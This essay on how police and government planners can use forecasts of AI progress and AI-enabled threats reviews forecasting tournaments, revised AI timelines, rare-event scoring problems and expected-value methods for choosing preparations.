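The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the near future accurately held particular views about the distant future.

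The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers became known. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A planner who can get ten independent estimates should therefore prefer their median to the most impressive person's estimate.

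The individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and the simple rules do well on both. Before paying for a forecast, a police force should draw a straight line through its own figures for the past five years and ask the forecaster why the future will be different.

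### Distant and rare events

In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell close to chance by about five years ahead. Forecasts about AI also have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would match people, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing.

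Forecasters' short-term accuracy can help a planner choose whom to hire for short-term forecasts, but the tournament offers little evidence that it shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a different survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

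Forecasting scores can also mislead when events are rare. Suppose the true chance of some kind of attack is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. In a year without an attack, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001, so the second looks slightly better. The chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten will probably have the better record after a decade.

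When attacks are too rare for an agency to score forecasts of them, it can partly work around the problem by scoring forecasts of more common events that lead up to an attack, such as arrests for attempted purchases of restricted chemicals. It then has to assume that someone who is good at forecasting arrests is also good at forecasting attacks, and it cannot test that assumption because there are too few attacks.

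### Vague outcomes

Many AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Other forecasters define it differently, and the choice of definition can affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, one group's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while another group's median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116.

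Part of the gap may be reasonable, because an AI system can exist for years before companies reorganise their work around it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. A fraud investigator mostly needs a fourth date, when criminals will start using the capability, which none of the large surveys covers.

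Tournament organisers can make a vague question answerable by naming a judge. One question in the existential risk tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Organisers can score these forecasts in 2030, but the forecasts are about what one philosopher will say. If Bostrom uses a stricter definition than a police force needs, the force could be dealing with very capable AI agents for years before he affirms that AGI exists.

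The wording of a forecast affects plans as well as predicted dates. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An exercise director should therefore describe what the AI in the scenario can do, without calling it AGI.

### Experts who stay apart

More discussion does not always lead experts to agree. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the median expert in the existential risk tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly reduced this nearly eightfold difference.

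It is better to test a decision at both 0.38% and 3% than to use the average, about 1.7%, which perhaps almost nobody in either group believes. Without settling the dispute, a planner can go ahead with a measure that is worth its cost even at 0.38% and drop one that is not worth its cost even at 3%. The disagreement matters only for measures that fall between the two, and for those a minister has to choose openly which group to believe.

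Which group expects faster AI progress can also change over time, so an analyst can't rely on older results to know which is more cautious. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress on at least one measure: when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

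### Forecasters who underestimated AI

The largest errors in the 2022 tournament were about AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
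| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, which is little better.

More recent forecasts had the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the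 end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but he also reports his own failures, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Company leaders did surprisingly well at forecasting. Todd writes that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Heavily discounting companies' claims would have made analysts' forecasts worse over this period, though analysts are right to note a company's commercial motive when they grade it as a source.

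Bringing every forecast forward by a few years would also be a mistake, because forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters also expected AI to help novices much more than it did in the laboratory trial described earlier.

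The AI forecasts that were too low were mostly about test scores and, to a lesser extent, sales. Forecasts about changes in the wider world were more accurate or were too high. Crime belongs with these wider changes, since it depends on what offenders want and can organise as well as on what a model can do. So an analyst should expect model capabilities to arrive sooner than forecasters say, without assuming that the crimes will follow at the same speed.

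### A date that moves by years

Forecasts of the most advanced AI moved several times during 2026. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. According to FutureSearch, which helped write the original forecast, two of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 because progress seemed slower than expected. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier.

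| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI can replace a leading AI company's programmers | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, with a similar shift by Lifland |
| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All of the update's authors: probably in 2027 |

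Replacing researchers is the harder of the two milestones, so the last forecast is a bigger change than the dates alone suggest. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much.

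Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a new estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They deserve credit for publishing that figure, because most people who write about the future don't let readers see how surprised they were. But METR's range for the overall speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecast date depends so heavily on this estimate that it could easily move again.

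Nine days after the update, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Defense One, a news site with a military audience, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Croxton's reason was that AI is speeding up research, which was also the AI Futures Project's main reason. The article and the update may share much of their evidence, so an analyst should hesitate to count them as independent.

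Sarma and colleagues, who wrote before these revisions, argue that the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 has "limited operational consequence". They are probably right for a government setting national strategy, which has to prepare in either case. The difference matters more to a police planner whose budget runs from April 2027 to March 2030, because AGI would arrive in the budget's first year if it came in late 2027 and after the budget had ended if it came in late 2030.

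A planner who followed the AI Futures Project's dates would have postponed purchases in January, brought them forward in April, left them unchanged in August and brought them forward again in November. A steadier approach is to ask how much each decision depends on the date. Suspects already use chatbots, so training detectives to preserve a suspect's chatbot records is useful whether superhuman AI arrives in 2027 or 2035, and the force can fund it now.

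When equipment is expensive and may soon be obsolete, a force may do better to reserve it than to buy it now. Suppose a force might need a £600,000 system within three years, and a supplier will accept a £60,000 fee to hold the price and deliver within three months of an order. If the chance of needing the system is 30%, the expected cost of this arrangement is £60,000 + 0.3 × £600,000 = £240,000. If the chance is 70%, it is £480,000. Waiting is cheaper than buying now as long as the chance is below 90%, so raising the forecast from 30% to 70% would not change the decision.

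The arrangement works only if the force notices the need at least three months before the harm. It would not work for specialist staff, who may take two years to recruit and train. The planner should start filling those posts early and choose skills useful in several futures, such as examining computer logs. Reviewing the rest of the money on fixed dates, every six months, would keep the force from reopening the budget after each new forecast.

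### From a national forecast to one police force

Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of a major AI-assisted attack in England and Wales within five years. The chance of no attack in five years is then 80%. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is:

1 − 0.8^(1/5) = 0.044, or about 4.4%

England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces. If the risk is spread evenly among them, each force's share is:

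4.4% ÷ 43 = about 0.1% a year

At that rate, a force would expect such an attack in its area about once in a thousand years. Its chief has to weigh that risk against burglaries and domestic violence that will certainly happen this week.

Spreading the risk evenly across forces is only a simplifying assumption. If half the risk were in London, the Metropolitan Police would face about 2.2% a year and each of the other forces about 0.05%. The forecast doesn't indicate which distribution is closer to the truth. A planner has to get that from intelligence about targets and suspects. The forecast also leaves out who would attack and how, so a chief who fully accepts the 20% figure still can't tell whether to guard a stadium, visit a chemical supplier or patch a server.

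Dividing the 4.4% by 43 would be wrong for threats that might affect every force at once, such as a cyberattack on software they all use or an AI system that nobody could stop. Each force would then face the full 4.4%. Before dividing, the planner should check whether the event in the forecast would happen in only one place.

The calculation does help planners decide who should prepare. If each of the 43 forces spent £100,000 a year on its own specialist for an attack confined to one place, the total would be £4.3 million a year, and most of the specialists would never see a case in their careers. One national team could cost much less and travel wherever it was needed. Each force would still need enough training to know when to call the team and to manage until it arrived.

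### What the RAND review recommends

Sarma and colleagues write that someone who knows an event has a 20% chance has learned little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts.

To choose between security measures, a minister needs to know how much each would reduce the chance of an attack and what each would cost. A forecast that the chance is 20% provides neither. Suppose it would fall to 12% if phone companies verified where emergency calls came from, at a cost of £2 million, and to 19% if the police bought more armed vehicles, for £1 million. Verification would cost £250,000 for each percentage point and the vehicles £1 million, so verification would be the better purchase.

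The review therefore recommends conditional questions about how a forecast would change under different decisions. Researchers have begun to ask conditional questions. In a pilot study by METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. But that condition is an event outside a police force's control, not a decision it can make. In the biological risk survey, experts considered how far safeguards would lower the danger, which is closer to what planners need.

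Conditional forecasts are hard to check. If phone companies verify calls, nobody will see what would have happened without verification. Forecasters may also treat the condition as evidence of the threat. A forecaster asked about the risk of an attack in a year when ministers double the budget for armed police might give a higher figure, reasoning that ministers would do this only if they had seen alarming intelligence. The question should specify that ministers made the decision for a reason unrelated to the threat.

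Sarma and colleagues identify gaps in the research. AGI has not arrived by their definition, so nobody can score forecasters' records on predicting it. Tests of AI stop being useful within a year or two, as models reach the top marks. A few people built the most influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results. Economists and historians of technology have taken little part in the research. Yearly assessments would be too slow if major changes came in the late 2020s.

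Language models wrote most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers disclose this and say that they had to correct false citations. The review summarizes other people's published work and makes no new forecast, so an analyst who wants to rely on one of its numbers should go to the original survey.

The main practical advice from Sarma and colleagues is to plan across several futures. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would strain existing arrangements, then looking for preparations that work in many of them. They compare this with military planning, where officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also warn against planning only for the future that seems comfortable and likely.

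That advice suits a defence ministry better than a small police force. A ministry can prepare separate plans for several wars, but a force with one emergency planner may manage only two AI exercises a year. Far too many scenarios are plausible and serious to cover in those exercises, so the planner also has to judge which are more likely.

In the review, Sarma and colleagues are also cautious about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change policy dramatically after any single one. They prefer triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Their caution is sensible for broad national policy, where people will argue about what a threshold means. It applies less to a local trigger, such as a set number of hoax calls, that leads to a small action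 agreed in advance.

### When a rough forecast is good enough

Defenders of forecasting can reply that a planner can rank preparations without an exact probability. A force that refuses to estimate anything will still spend its money, probably on whatever was in the news. The invented figures below compare three preparations that would each cost £100,000.

| Preparation | Chance of needing it within three years | Loss it would prevent | Expected saving |
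|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff to deal with cloned-voice fraud | 70–100% | £500,000 | £350,000–500,000 |
| Plan for a flood of synthetic emergency calls | 2–15% | £4 million | £80,000–600,000 |
| Buy weapons against hijacked care robots | 0.01–1% | £5 million | £500–50,000 |

The estimates are very rough, and the top of the robot range is 100 times the bottom. But the robots come last at every point in the ranges, and the weapons would never save as much as they cost, so the planner can reject them without more research.

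A planner cannot rank the call plan against the fraud training, because the ranges of their estimated savings overlap. The call plan might save more than the fraud training, or less than it costs. Better information is worth paying for here, and the control room may be able to supply some by working out how many calls it can take. A rough forecast is good enough when the options differ by more than the errors in the estimates.

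Forecast errors also matter less when they affect every option in the same way. Suppose forecasters have put every AI threat at a third of its true likelihood. Correcting the estimates wouldn't change the order of the threats, so the error doesn't affect how a planner should divide an AI budget among them. But a planner dividing money between AI threats and burglary would give AI too little.

Ranking by expected loss becomes unreliable when one option involves an enormous loss. A catastrophe costing £1 trillion has an expected loss of £1 million if its probability is one in a million, and £1 billion if its probability is one in a thousand. No tournament has shown that anyone can tell those two probabilities apart. The catastrophe's place in the ranking would depend almost entirely on a guess, so planners should consider it separately.
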